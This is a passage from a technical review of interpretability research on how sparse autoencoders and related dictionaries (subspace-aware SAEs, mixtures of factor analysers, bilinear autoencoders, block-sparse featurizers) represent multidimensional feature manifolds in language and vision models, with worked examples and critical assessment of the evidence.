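where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relation between two latents, and is zero exactly when they are independent given the states of all the others. If topic affects two latents only through a third latent, the third latent explains the correlation and the coupling between the first two is zero.

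Computing the full distribution would require summing over every combination of states. The researchers avoid this by fitting the model to predict each latent's state from the states of the others. They add a penalty that pushes weak couplings to zero, then run a community-detection algorithm on the absolute values of the couplings to find groups of strongly related latents. Finally, they check each group by running PCA and looking for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components.

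The signs of the couplings within a group should indicate how the SAE represents the manifold.

| Regime | Number of latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more than k | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Mixed |

In the synthetic test, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true manifolds when the SAE had about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the ten or eleven that capture should require. The groups also recovered the correct shapes.

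### Three latents on an arc

A small example shows what the couplings add. Suppose a concept occupies a quarter of a circle, and latents A, B and C have decoder directions at 0°, 45° and 90°. All three latents are inactive on the 7,000 inputs where the concept is absent. Each latent is active alone on 1,000 inputs, and each pair is active together on only one input, because of noise.

We can calculate the coupling of A and C from the inputs on which B is inactive:

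J = ¼ ln[(both active × neither active) / (only A × only C)] = ¼ ln[(1 × 7,000) / (1,000 × 1,000)] ≈ −1.24.

If A and C were unrelated, they would have been active together on about 143 of these inputs, and J would be zero.

| Pair | Cosine of decoder directions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.71 | −1.24 |
| B and C | 0.71 | −1.24 |
| A and C | 0.00 | −1.24 |

A and C look unrelated by cosine similarity, but the couplings link all three latents equally. The ordinary correlation between the states of A and C is only −0.11, because both are inactive most of the time.

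Engels and colleagues' method would still put A and C in the same cluster because B connects them. But if the latents were 70° apart, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.34, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate all three, even though the couplings would not change. Cosine clustering can also miss a captured manifold, and Engels and colleagues suggested Jaccard similarity for that case.

The example also shows a problem with using the signs to identify the regime. Suppose we add inputs that don't involve the concept until all three latents are inactive on a million inputs. The coupling is then exactly zero. With seven million, it is +0.49, because even a single joint activation is more than we would expect from two such rare latents. The latents still behave exactly as before whenever the concept is present. Whether a group appears shattered or captured can therefore depend on how common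 the concept is in the data, and the group may disappear at some frequency in between.

Negative couplings between rare latents are also hard to estimate. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 0.2% of tokens are both active on about four tokens in a million, so it takes several million tokens to distinguish them from latents that exclude each other. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* reports a good fit for recordings of 40 neurons, which have 780 possible couplings, whereas an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million.

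### Comparing five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely two latents are related:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
- the correlation between their activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the two are active together with how often chance would predict
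- the Ising coupling

They used labels to select the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperatures), then checked whether each measure was high for pairs of latents from the same manifold and low for pairs from different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation did not recover them.

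This comparison is the most direct evidence against cosine clustering, but it involves only nine latents, with nine pairs inside a group and 27 between groups. It also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler. Conditional probability should work best for latents that are often active together, and should miss those that exclude each other. Its success suggests that the nine latents were mostly the kind that are often active together, so the comparison barely tested mutually exclusive latents, for which negative couplings would be most useful.

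Other work suggests that decoder directions still carry some information about which latents occur together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) divided latents into a few large groups by how often they occur together, and found that a classifier could predict a latent's group from its decoder direction better than chance. Cosine similarity may therefore be good enough to find broad regions of related latents, but unreliable for finding the small group that covers one curve.

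### Manifolds found without labels

Bhalla and colleagues applied the full method to one of the Llama SAEs, with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, three of the concepts for which they already had labelled data. It also found a manifold they had not looked for, which seems to represent uncertainty in scientific text, ordered by the degree of measurement error or imprecision.

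They compared several ways of displaying a group's shape, using weekdays and colours. Projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions showed the shape most faithfully. Rebuilding the activations from the group's latents alone, as Engels and colleagues had done, was less accurate. This makes sense if the group is incomplete, because three latents may span the right subspace even when they are active on only part of the curve.

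Bhalla and colleagues present their method as a way to generate hypotheses about a model, and the uncertainty manifold is one of these. They did not report an experiment that edits this manifold and measures the effect on the output. They call recovering manifolds from a trained SAE "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several things obscure which latents activate together.

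Even an arbitrary group of latents can appear to form a shape. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of latents whose reconstructed activations fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as they would if the model were representing a mixture of three or four states. He grouped latents whose decoder directions lie near a shared subspace, so latents with perpendicular directions can belong to the same group. The search produced 13 candidates, but three groups of randomly chosen latents also passed the geometric screening.

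Levinson then tested whether a point's position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. If it didn't, the shape might appear only because the latents respond to different contexts, and the model might not use the positions between them. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of points, and none of the random groups did. Steering was less informative because the random groups' scores overlapped with those of most candidates. Random groups would also be a useful control for the Ising method, especially when nobody knows in advance what the manifold represents.

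### Unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues argue that broken-up manifolds explain some well-known problems with SAEs. For example, SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, perhaps only because they divide the same curves at different places.

They tested part of this claim by comparing their own SAEs. Decoder directions matched poorly across SAEs, and so did latent activations on random text. But latent activations matched well on points from a particular manifold, so the SAEs seem to preserve the same shape while dividing it differently. The SAEs differed in design, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random initialisation.

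Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of initialisation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. The unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of this smaller subspace were similar across SAEs.

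They also reproduced the effect with synthetic 32-dimensional data, in which 80 of the 100 true directions were unrelated and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the unrelated directions almost every time, but a latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring in another SAE. The SAEs had found the plane, but their latents often pointed in different directions within it.

This supports the mechanism that Bhalla and colleagues propose, but not the claim that curved concepts are the main cause of unstable latents. The unstable latents in GPT-2 together had an effective dimension about 60% that of the activation space, far more than a single circle or helix would have. They mostly responded to fragments of words, capitalisation and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. The share of unstable latents also depended heavily on the type of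 SAE. Fewer than 1% were unstable in SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises from a shared subspace.

### Steering with a single latent

Steering with individual latents also often works poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that pushing an activation along one latent's direction moves it off the manifold. On the weekday circle, for example, if we start at Monday and add the unit vector for Tuesday, we reach an angle halfway between the two days, but at 1.8 times the usual distance from the centre. Adding three times the vector gets us about three quarters of the way to Tuesday's angle, but at 3.7 times the usual distance. If distance from the centre represents intensity, this point represents an extremely strong mention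 of a time late on Monday.

Bhalla and colleagues argue for this explanation but do not test it. They moved activations between centroids and saw smooth changes in the output, but did not compare this with steering with a single latent on the same prompts.

Other studies confirm the problem but don't establish its cause. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that small changes in steering strength can have disproportionate effects, and that steering one concept can affect similar words. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) finds that steering one SAE latent generally changes several concepts, even though different latents affect separate subspaces.

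*Look Before You Steer* (2026) comes closest to a test. It finds that the arrangement of neighbouring decoder directions partly predicts how hard one has to push a latent to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation reached 0.55 in magnitude for Gemma 2 models, but only 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. Latents that cover part of a curve would have close neighbours, but so would duplicates and latents for closely related words.

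### How a curve can absorb latents

The number of latents that an SAE uses on one curve also affects what else it can represent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. An SAE has N latents to divide among features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. Training should then minimise

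Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

This assumes that each latent helps represent only one feature and that different features lie in orthogonal subspaces. Neither assumption is strictly true of real SAEs.

If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each. An SAE with N latents then does best by giving one to each of the N most common features, so a larger SAE always finds more features. But if a feature forms a curve, adding latents to it can keep reducing the loss. Dividing a common curve more finely may then reduce the loss more than representing a rare feature.

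To find out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that every feature's loss falls as n^−β. At the optimum, one more latent must reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, which means that pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for every feature. It follows that

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If α is less than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, common features take up most of the latents, and the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features.

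A single curve is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one latent. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE found only 3 million features and used the remaining latents, about 97 million, on the manifold. These numbers are plausible if β is about 0.05, because the 97-millionth latent on the manifold then reduces the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly as much as adding the 3-millionth feature does.

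### Whether real SAEs do this

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They estimated β by training SAEs on simple shapes. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05.

When Michaud and colleagues also varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions. The SAE had probably learned two latents per axis, one for each direction, because activations cannot be negative. Apart from that doubling, this is close to capture. They regard this result as the strongest argument that real manifolds do not take up large numbers of latents, since the weekday feature in GPT-2 also varies in intensity.

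The argument may not apply to every kind of SAE. The SAEs in these experiments activate a latent when its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold makes a latent active within 18° of its direction at a radius of 1, the same latent is inactive everywhere on a circle of radius 0.9 and active within about 62° at a radius of 2. Narrow pieces therefore don't work well for these SAEs when the radius varies. A TopK SAE chooses latents by rank, and without bias terms, scaling an activation doesn't change the ranking, so it could divide a curve into narrow pieces at every radius. The circles and spheres in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic test all had a fixed radius, so their results don't show whether the argument depends on the kind of SAE.

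Michaud and colleagues estimated α from how often latents are active in two published SAEs for Gemma 2. With the latents sorted by frequency, the frequencies fell with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, and they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because splitting a common feature among many latents would itself flatten the frequency curve.

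They also checked directly whether many latents share a low-dimensional manifold, in which case each should have a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents that had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours were all dead, meaning that they did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens.

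This check would miss moderate crowding. When latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only if there are about 26 latents; with ten, the similarity is 0.81. There is some evidence of this milder redundancy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered SAE latents by direction and compared the number of latents in a typical cluster with the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance. The ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. Both ratios are close to the two latents per dimension at which Michaud and colleagues' SAEs stopped improving, and far below the millions in their simulation.

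## Dictionaries for language models whose units are subspaces

The redundancy ratios come from *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Dalili and Mahdavi also propose a remedy. They make each dictionary unit a block of several directions, so latents need no regrouping after training. Researchers have tried other kinds of larger unit on language models. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analysers. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation.

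| Design | How units combine | Shape of a unit | Dimensions per unit | Edits tried on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace-aware SAE | They add | Flat, through the origin | The user sets a maximum, and training can use fewer | None |
| Mixture of factor analysers | They compete for each activation | Flat, around a centroid | Ten in every region | Moving toward a centroid, patching chosen components |
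| Bilinear autoencoder | They add, but as products of activation entries | A flat subspace with curved level surfaces | Chosen by hand in 2025, by training in 2026 | None |

### Covering a circle with rays

Suppose a feature forms a circle of radius one, and an SAE can use only one latent for each point, which limits its reconstruction to a single ray. With n evenly spaced rays, the error is largest for points halfway between two neighboring rays. These points are at an angle of π/n from each ray, so their error is sin(π/n).

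| Rays | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.05 |

An error of 0.1 takes 32 rays, and halving the error again takes twice as many. A single plane reconstructs the circle exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a similar result for more dimensions. Suppose the points of a feature fill a sphere of radius t, or at least a patch of it, in a subspace of k dimensions. If the SAE may use j latents for each point, the number it needs for an error of at most ε is

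N ≥ C (t/ε)^((k − j)/j) for j < k,

where C does not depend on ε. With one latent per point, the exponent is k − 1. Once j reaches k, the bound no longer applies, and k latents are enough for zero error. The proof allows negative activations, so each latent covers a whole line and the circle above would need only 16.

The bound is much less relevant to curves. Its k is the embedding dimension, although Dalili and Mahdavi call it the intrinsic dimension, and a curve in three or more dimensions does not fill a patch of a sphere. Haiku's curve of character counts lies in six dimensions, but the number of rays needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, as for a circle, rather than (1/ε)⁵.

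### Why the penalty favours more latents

Real SAEs can use many latents at once, so the bound alone doesn't explain why they split a plane. Dalili and Mahdavi's second argument concerns SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' activations. For one activation x, the loss is

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

In the circle example with λ = 0.1 and two latents at right angles, reconstructing the point halfway between them exactly requires an activation of 0.71 on each latent, but the penalty shrinks both activations to 0.61. The squared-error term is then 0.010 and the penalty 0.121, for a total loss of 0.131. A third latent in the direction of this point can replace both, with an activation of 0.9 and a loss of 0.095. Two latents are enough to represent the plane, but the SAE can still reduce its loss by adding a third.

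The same happens in any subspace of two or more dimensions. When k perpendicular latents are all active, the penalty leaves an error of length λ√k. Activating another latent lowers the loss whenever its dot product with this error exceeds λ, and a latent that points along the error always meets this condition. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if the SAE has a spare latent, rotating it toward such a direction leaves the loss unchanged at first and then reduces it, so training has a path away from the compact solution.

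They also argue, less formally, that splitting continues until every direction is within an angle of about λ/t of some latent, which would take on the order of (t/λ)^(k−1) latents. They identify this with the case of one latent per point. On a circle, however, the best solution rarely uses just one. With λ = 0.1 and many evenly spaced latents, it uses two neighbouring latents for about 90% of points, and adding another latent between them always lowers the loss a little. So the penalty does favour splitting, because closely spaced latents reduce the sum of activations, even though the SAE can reconstruct the circle without them.

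The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Bhalla and colleagues found that these SAEs also divide curves among their latents, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

### Blocks instead of single latents

A subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) has K blocks of r directions each. For block i, the encoder computes r numbers, pᵢ = Eᵢx, which can be negative. The SAE keeps the s blocks with the greatest length ‖pᵢ‖ and adds up their contributions Dᵢpᵢ. Training minimises

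Σ ‖x − Σ Dᵢpᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖DᵢEᵢ‖∗,

where the outer sum in the first term runs over activations, the inner one over the blocks kept for each, and the last one over all blocks. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If a feature needs only two of a block's dimensions, shrinking the others to zero reduces this term. Another loss term trains blocks that would otherwise hardly ever be active.

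In a block for weekdays, the direction of pᵢ could represent the day, and its length could represent the intensity. The sparsity limit applies to whole blocks, so using both coordinates of the plane counts no more toward the limit than using one.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every global minimum puts the whole feature in one block if the feature is spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions and occurs alone, the SAE uses one block at a time, r is at least k, and λ is less than t²/k. The minima differ only in which block holds the feature and how that block's axes are rotated.

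This theorem does not guarantee that each block will contain only one feature. A six-dimensional block can hold three unrelated planes, and the objective does not prevent features from sharing a block. It also doesn't identify useful axes within a block, which Dalili and Mahdavi list as a limitation.

They also expect blocks to need less training data. That would help, because collecting activations for a million tokens from Mistral 7B took them about 197 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the SAE's forward and backward passes. But their formulas show an advantage only for features with many dimensions. For a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with an error of 10% and a 95% chance of success, SASA needs at most about 530,000 examples of the feature, and an SAE with 16 lines needs at least about 90. We can't tell from these bounds which method needs more data in practice.

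### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 2,048 blocks of six directions, and on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 4,096 blocks of eight. Ten blocks were active for each token. They compared the results with those of existing SAEs trained on twice as many tokens, including the Mistral SAE from Engels and colleagues.

| Measure | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, standard | Mistral, SASA |
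|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Active coordinates per token | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Prediction score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

The prediction score measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. SASA did better than the standard SAE on Mistral 7B while using far fewer active coordinates, but did slightly worse on GPT-2. The comparison does not isolate the effect of blocks, because SASA and the standard SAEs also differed in other ways, and the standard SAEs may not have needed all their training tokens.

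Absorption is a failure related to splitting. An SAE's latent for words that begin with S might stay inactive on "snake" because a latent for that word already encodes its first letter. The general latent then has exceptions that are missing from its description. The benchmark measures how often this happens with first letters.

A fairer comparison used the same data and training budget for six designs on GPT-2. Mean absorption was 26.7% for a standard ReLU SAE, 11.4% for a TopK SAE and 4.6% for SASA. Much of the reduction in the table may therefore come from keeping a fixed number of units rather than from using blocks. SASA and the TopK SAE scored almost the same on automated interpretability (0.833 and 0.831), but SASA left 1.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE.

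The absorption measure may also favour blocks. It sums the contributions of at most three individual latents outside the main ones for a letter. If a block represented the letter in place of the general latent, its contribution could spread over six coordinates, and the measure would miss part of it. Measuring each block's total contribution would avoid this.

### One block for days, months and years

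Engels and colleagues found 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years in GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi report that one SASA block with six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons. They found it by ranking blocks on how well each block's length separated time words from other tokens. A PCA plot of the block's coordinates shows days, months, seasons and years in different regions.

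Going from 35 directions to 6 is a large reduction, but the 35 may not all have represented one feature. If the three circles that Engels and colleagues found now share a block, then SASA has stopped splitting each circle but has combined several features into one unit. Engels and colleagues' test for mixtures could help settle this, but Dalili and Mahdavi do not report applying it. The block probably doesn't contain everything the model represents about time, since PCA on GPT-2's own activations for time words needed 14 dimensions to explain 90% of the variance.

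Dalili and Mahdavi also say that the block recovers the cyclic order of the seasons. To show this, they fitted a linear map from the block's six coordinates to a circle, using each month's average coordinates and its correct position in the year, and then averaged the mapped months within each season. A linear map from six coordinates can reproduce about half the variation in a circle of twelve months even if the months are arranged at random, and averaging three months at a time removes much of the remaining error. Their plot is therefore weak evidence that the months already formed a circle in the block.

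A user could try to change the day by replacing the block's contribution:

x* = x + Dᵢ(p′ − pᵢ),

where p′ is the block's average coordinates for the new day. This would leave the rest of the activation in place. Dalili and Mahdavi plan to study steering but have not tested it, so their results concern reconstruction, absorption and interpretability.

### Regions that compete

A mixture of factor analysers assigns each activation mainly to one region instead of adding up several units. Region i has a centroid μᵢ and a matrix Wᵢ with ten columns, and describes its activations as

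x = μᵢ + Wᵢz + noise,

where z contains ten independent numbers with a normal distribution. Each region is therefore a flat, ten-dimensional patch, with some noise in every direction. Its responsibility for an activation is

Rᵢ(x) = πᵢpᵢ(x) / Σ πⱼpⱼ(x),

where pᵢ(x) is the probability density that region i gives to x, and πᵢ is the share of all activations that the model expects from that region. The responsibilities sum to one, so when one region's increases, the others' must decrease. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

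Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions covered a broad topic, such as film genres, while others covered one word in different contexts. In the film region, different columns of W separated fantasy, television and detective stories.

Competition makes it harder to represent concepts that occur together. If an activation contains both a weekday and a colour, one region has to account for both, either through its centroid or within its ten dimensions. SAEs that use landmarks have a similar limit, although a region's ten dimensions make it more flexible than a landmark.

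A region's flat shape also means that a larger concept may need several regions. Shafran and colleagues found neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Of 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Finding the whole concept therefore still requires grouping regions, here by the distance between their centroids. A single region could contain the weekday circle, but its probability would be highest at the circle's centre, where there is no day.

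### Editing with regions

Shafran and colleagues propose two edits:

x* = (1 − α)x + αμ and x* = x + Wv.

The first moves the activation toward a region's centroid, and replaces the activation with the centroid when α is 1. The second shifts the activation within the region's subspace, in the direction and by the amount the user sets with v.

They tested the first edit on 250 randomly chosen regions per setting, using the prompt "I think that". A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. In Gemma, the median combined score was roughly twice that of SAE latents. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although layer 8 was an exception. Prompting and a supervised steering method both did better. They did not include the second edit in the benchmark, and the evidence for it is examples of the words it makes more likely.

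Another benchmark tests whether researchers can find the part of an activation that represents one property, such as the country a city is in, and change the model's answer by patching that part. A supervised procedure first selected the relevant components from each dictionary. The table compares the mixture's accuracy with that of SAEs and DAS, which learns a subspace for the property directly.

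| Property | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: mixture | Gemma: DAS | Llama: SAE | Llama: mixture | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on every property, while DAS did best on six of the eight. On the multiple-choice task in Llama, even plain PCA, with 74.3%, did better than the mixture.

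Shafran and colleagues then used only centroids in Gemma. Accuracy stayed at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, but fell from 80% to 39% for the multiple-choice task. The first three results therefore show the value of dividing activations into regions, but not of giving each region a subspace. Only the multiple-choice result gives clear evidence that the directions within regions matter.

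They also compared how much of each decomposition people or a language model could interpret in context. The share was 96% for the mixture and 29% for SAEs, based on 50 activations for each method. But the mixture has only two parts to interpret, the centroid and the shift within the region, while an SAE may have dozens. The score also covers only the parts included in a decomposition, so it could be high even if the decomposition left out much of the activation.

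### Latents that multiply

A latent in a bilinear autoencoder is the product of two weighted sums of the activation's entries:

zᵢ = (lᵢ·x)(rᵢ·x).

Combining such latents gives other quadratic functions. For example, let v₁ and v₂ be perpendicular vectors of length one, and take

z = (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)².

This is the squared distance from the origin within a plane, so it is the same everywhere on a circle centered at the origin. One combined latent could be active for every day of the week. Its value would show only the intensity, and a user would read the day from the two coordinates v₁·x and v₂·x. SASA chooses blocks in a similar way, since the squared length of Eᵢx is also a sum of squares.

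The autoencoder reconstructs all the products of pairs of entries in x, written xxᵀ, instead of x itself. For an activation with 1,024 entries, this means about a million products. Dooms and Gauderis avoid calculating them individually by writing the squared error as

zᵀGz − 2zᵀz + ‖x‖⁴, with Gᵢⱼ = (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

They also add a penalty that encourages each latent to be strongly active on only a small share of inputs.

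Reconstructing products has two drawbacks. The activations x and −x have identical products, so the latents cannot distinguish them. Also, if x is the sum of a weekday part p and a colour part q, then xxᵀ contains products of p with q as well as products of each part with itself. Features that add in the activation therefore do not simply add in the space the autoencoder reconstructs.

To find combinations of latents, Dooms and Gauderis passed 16,384 latents through a 2,048-dimensional bottleneck. They looked for groups of latents that interacted strongly in the bottleneck, combined ten latents from each group, and projected activations onto the three most important dimensions of the result. They inspected about 50 candidates from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, and roughly half showed some structure beyond straight directions. One of the best examples was an off-centre circle for the first digits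 of years.

### Letting training choose the dimension

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build the grouping into training. Each latent is a weighted sum of squares,

zᵢ = Σ Cᵢⱼ(wⱼ·x)²,

and all latents share the same list of directions wⱼ. Only 0.1% of the weights in C may be nonzero, but training decides where to put them, so some latents can use more directions than others. A circle would need two directions and a sphere three.

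In the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, these composite latents gave lower reconstruction error than latents with only one direction each, and latents with no limit on their number of directions did better still. Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence that features with several dimensions are common. This ranking is weak evidence, though, because each design includes the more restricted ones as special cases and should be able to do at least as well. The number of dimensions the trained latents use is more informative. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the composite latents well, while the unrestricted ones generally used many more, so low reconstruction error alone does not lead to compact features.

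The latents also varied between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15–50%, but the structures that the whole dictionaries captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary SAEs. Using larger units therefore does not necessarily leave the dictionary with only one way to divide the activations.

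Neither paper on bilinear autoencoders tests whether the language model uses the subspaces that the autoencoders find. Dooms and colleagues suggest that knowing a latent's shape from its weights could help keep steering on the manifold. But holding one latent's value constant fixes only one number. In the weekday example, an edit could keep z the same while moving the activation any distance outside the plane. Rotating the coordinates v₁·x and v₂·x while leaving the other dimensions unchanged would test more directly whether the model uses the plane.

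## Block-sparse dictionaries in vision models

Position, viewing angle and lighting vary continuously, so image models are a natural place to look for multidimensional features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained block dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), on InceptionV1 (an image classifier), DINOv3 (which turns image patches into activations for other tasks) and SDXL (an image generator). Like SASA, BSFs select whole blocks, but Fel and colleagues derive this rule from explicit assumptions and test it on data where they know the right answer.

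### Why the penalty counts blocks

The derivation starts from Bhalla and colleagues' model, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. It adds the assumption that each manifold lies in its own subspace of b dimensions, so that

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + noise,

where Dᵢ contains b perpendicular directions of length one and zᵢ is now a vector of b coordinates. The noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in every direction. With probability 1 − q, block i is off and zᵢ is zero. With probability q, it is on, and zᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R and volume V.

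The most probable coordinates for a given activation then follow in three steps:

1. For given coordinates, the negative log probability of x is ‖x − ΣDᵢzᵢ‖² / 2σ², plus a constant.
2. In the prior, each block that is off contributes a factor of 1 − q, and each block that is on contributes q/V. If m blocks are on, the negative log of the prior is m log[(1 − q)V/q], plus a constant.
3. Adding these and multiplying by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

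½‖x − ΣDᵢzᵢ‖² + λm, with λ = σ² log[(1 − q)V/q].

The penalty depends on how many blocks are on, but not on where each zᵢ lies in its ball, because all positions are equally likely. For example, if σ = 1, q = 0.01, b = 2 and R = 10, then V is about 314 and λ about 10.3. When blocks don't overlap, switching one on reduces the squared error by the squared length of its coordinates. This is worthwhile if the length exceeds √(2λ), about 4.5 here.

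The penalty should depend only on the length ‖zᵢ‖ for a second reason, which is that the axes within a block are arbitrary. Rotating the directions in Dᵢ and rotating zᵢ to match leaves Dᵢzᵢ unchanged, so it should leave the penalty unchanged too. Since a rotation can take any point to any other point at the same distance from the origin, the penalty can depend only on that distance. Counting nonzero coordinates would instead give two points on the unit circle different penalties, 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0.71, 0.71), and rotating the axes by 45° would swap these values.

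The derivation shows which penalty suits these assumptions, but not whether networks satisfy them. It also does not determine the strength of the penalty, because V depends on the units. Rescaling the activations in the example so that R is 1 and σ is 0.1 lowers λ/σ² from 10.3 to 5.7 without changing the structure of the data. This matters little in practice, because users normally choose the number of active blocks directly. The prior also fills the whole ball, while a manifold may be only a thin curve inside it. A BSF therefore estimates the subspace, and the user has to work out the manifold's shape afterwards.

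### Three designs without a ReLU

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. In the table, Wᵢ and cᵢ are the learned encoder matrix and bias for block i.

| Design | Coordinates | Blocks that stay on | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Wᵢx + cᵢ | The k longest | Learned separately from the encoder |
| Grassmannian | γDᵢᵀx | The k longest | Perpendicular directions of length one within each block |
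| Group lasso | Wᵢx + cᵢ, then shrunk | Those longer than a learned threshold θᵢ | Learned separately from the encoder |

The Grassmannian design uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with a single learned number γ to correct the scale. Training lets the directions drift slightly and makes them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

The group lasso design replaces the count of active blocks with the sum of their lengths, Σ‖zᵢ‖, which is easier to minimise. It shrinks each block's coordinates to

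max(1 − θᵢ/‖zᵢ‖, 0) zᵢ.

With a threshold of 0.3, the coordinates (0.6, 0.8) become (0.42, 0.56), so their length falls from 1 to 0.7 and their direction stays the same. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) reports that the released code for this design leaves out the shrinking and keeps a block unchanged if its length exceeds the threshold. The code therefore implements a different method from the one described in the paper that introduced the design.

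None of the designs applies a ReLU to individual coordinates. With a ReLU, as in an SAE, two perpendicular directions could represent only a quarter of their plane, so a block would need extra directions to represent a whole circle. The ReLU would also cut off different points depending on the orientation of the axes, which conflicts with the argument from rotation.

### A test with known manifolds

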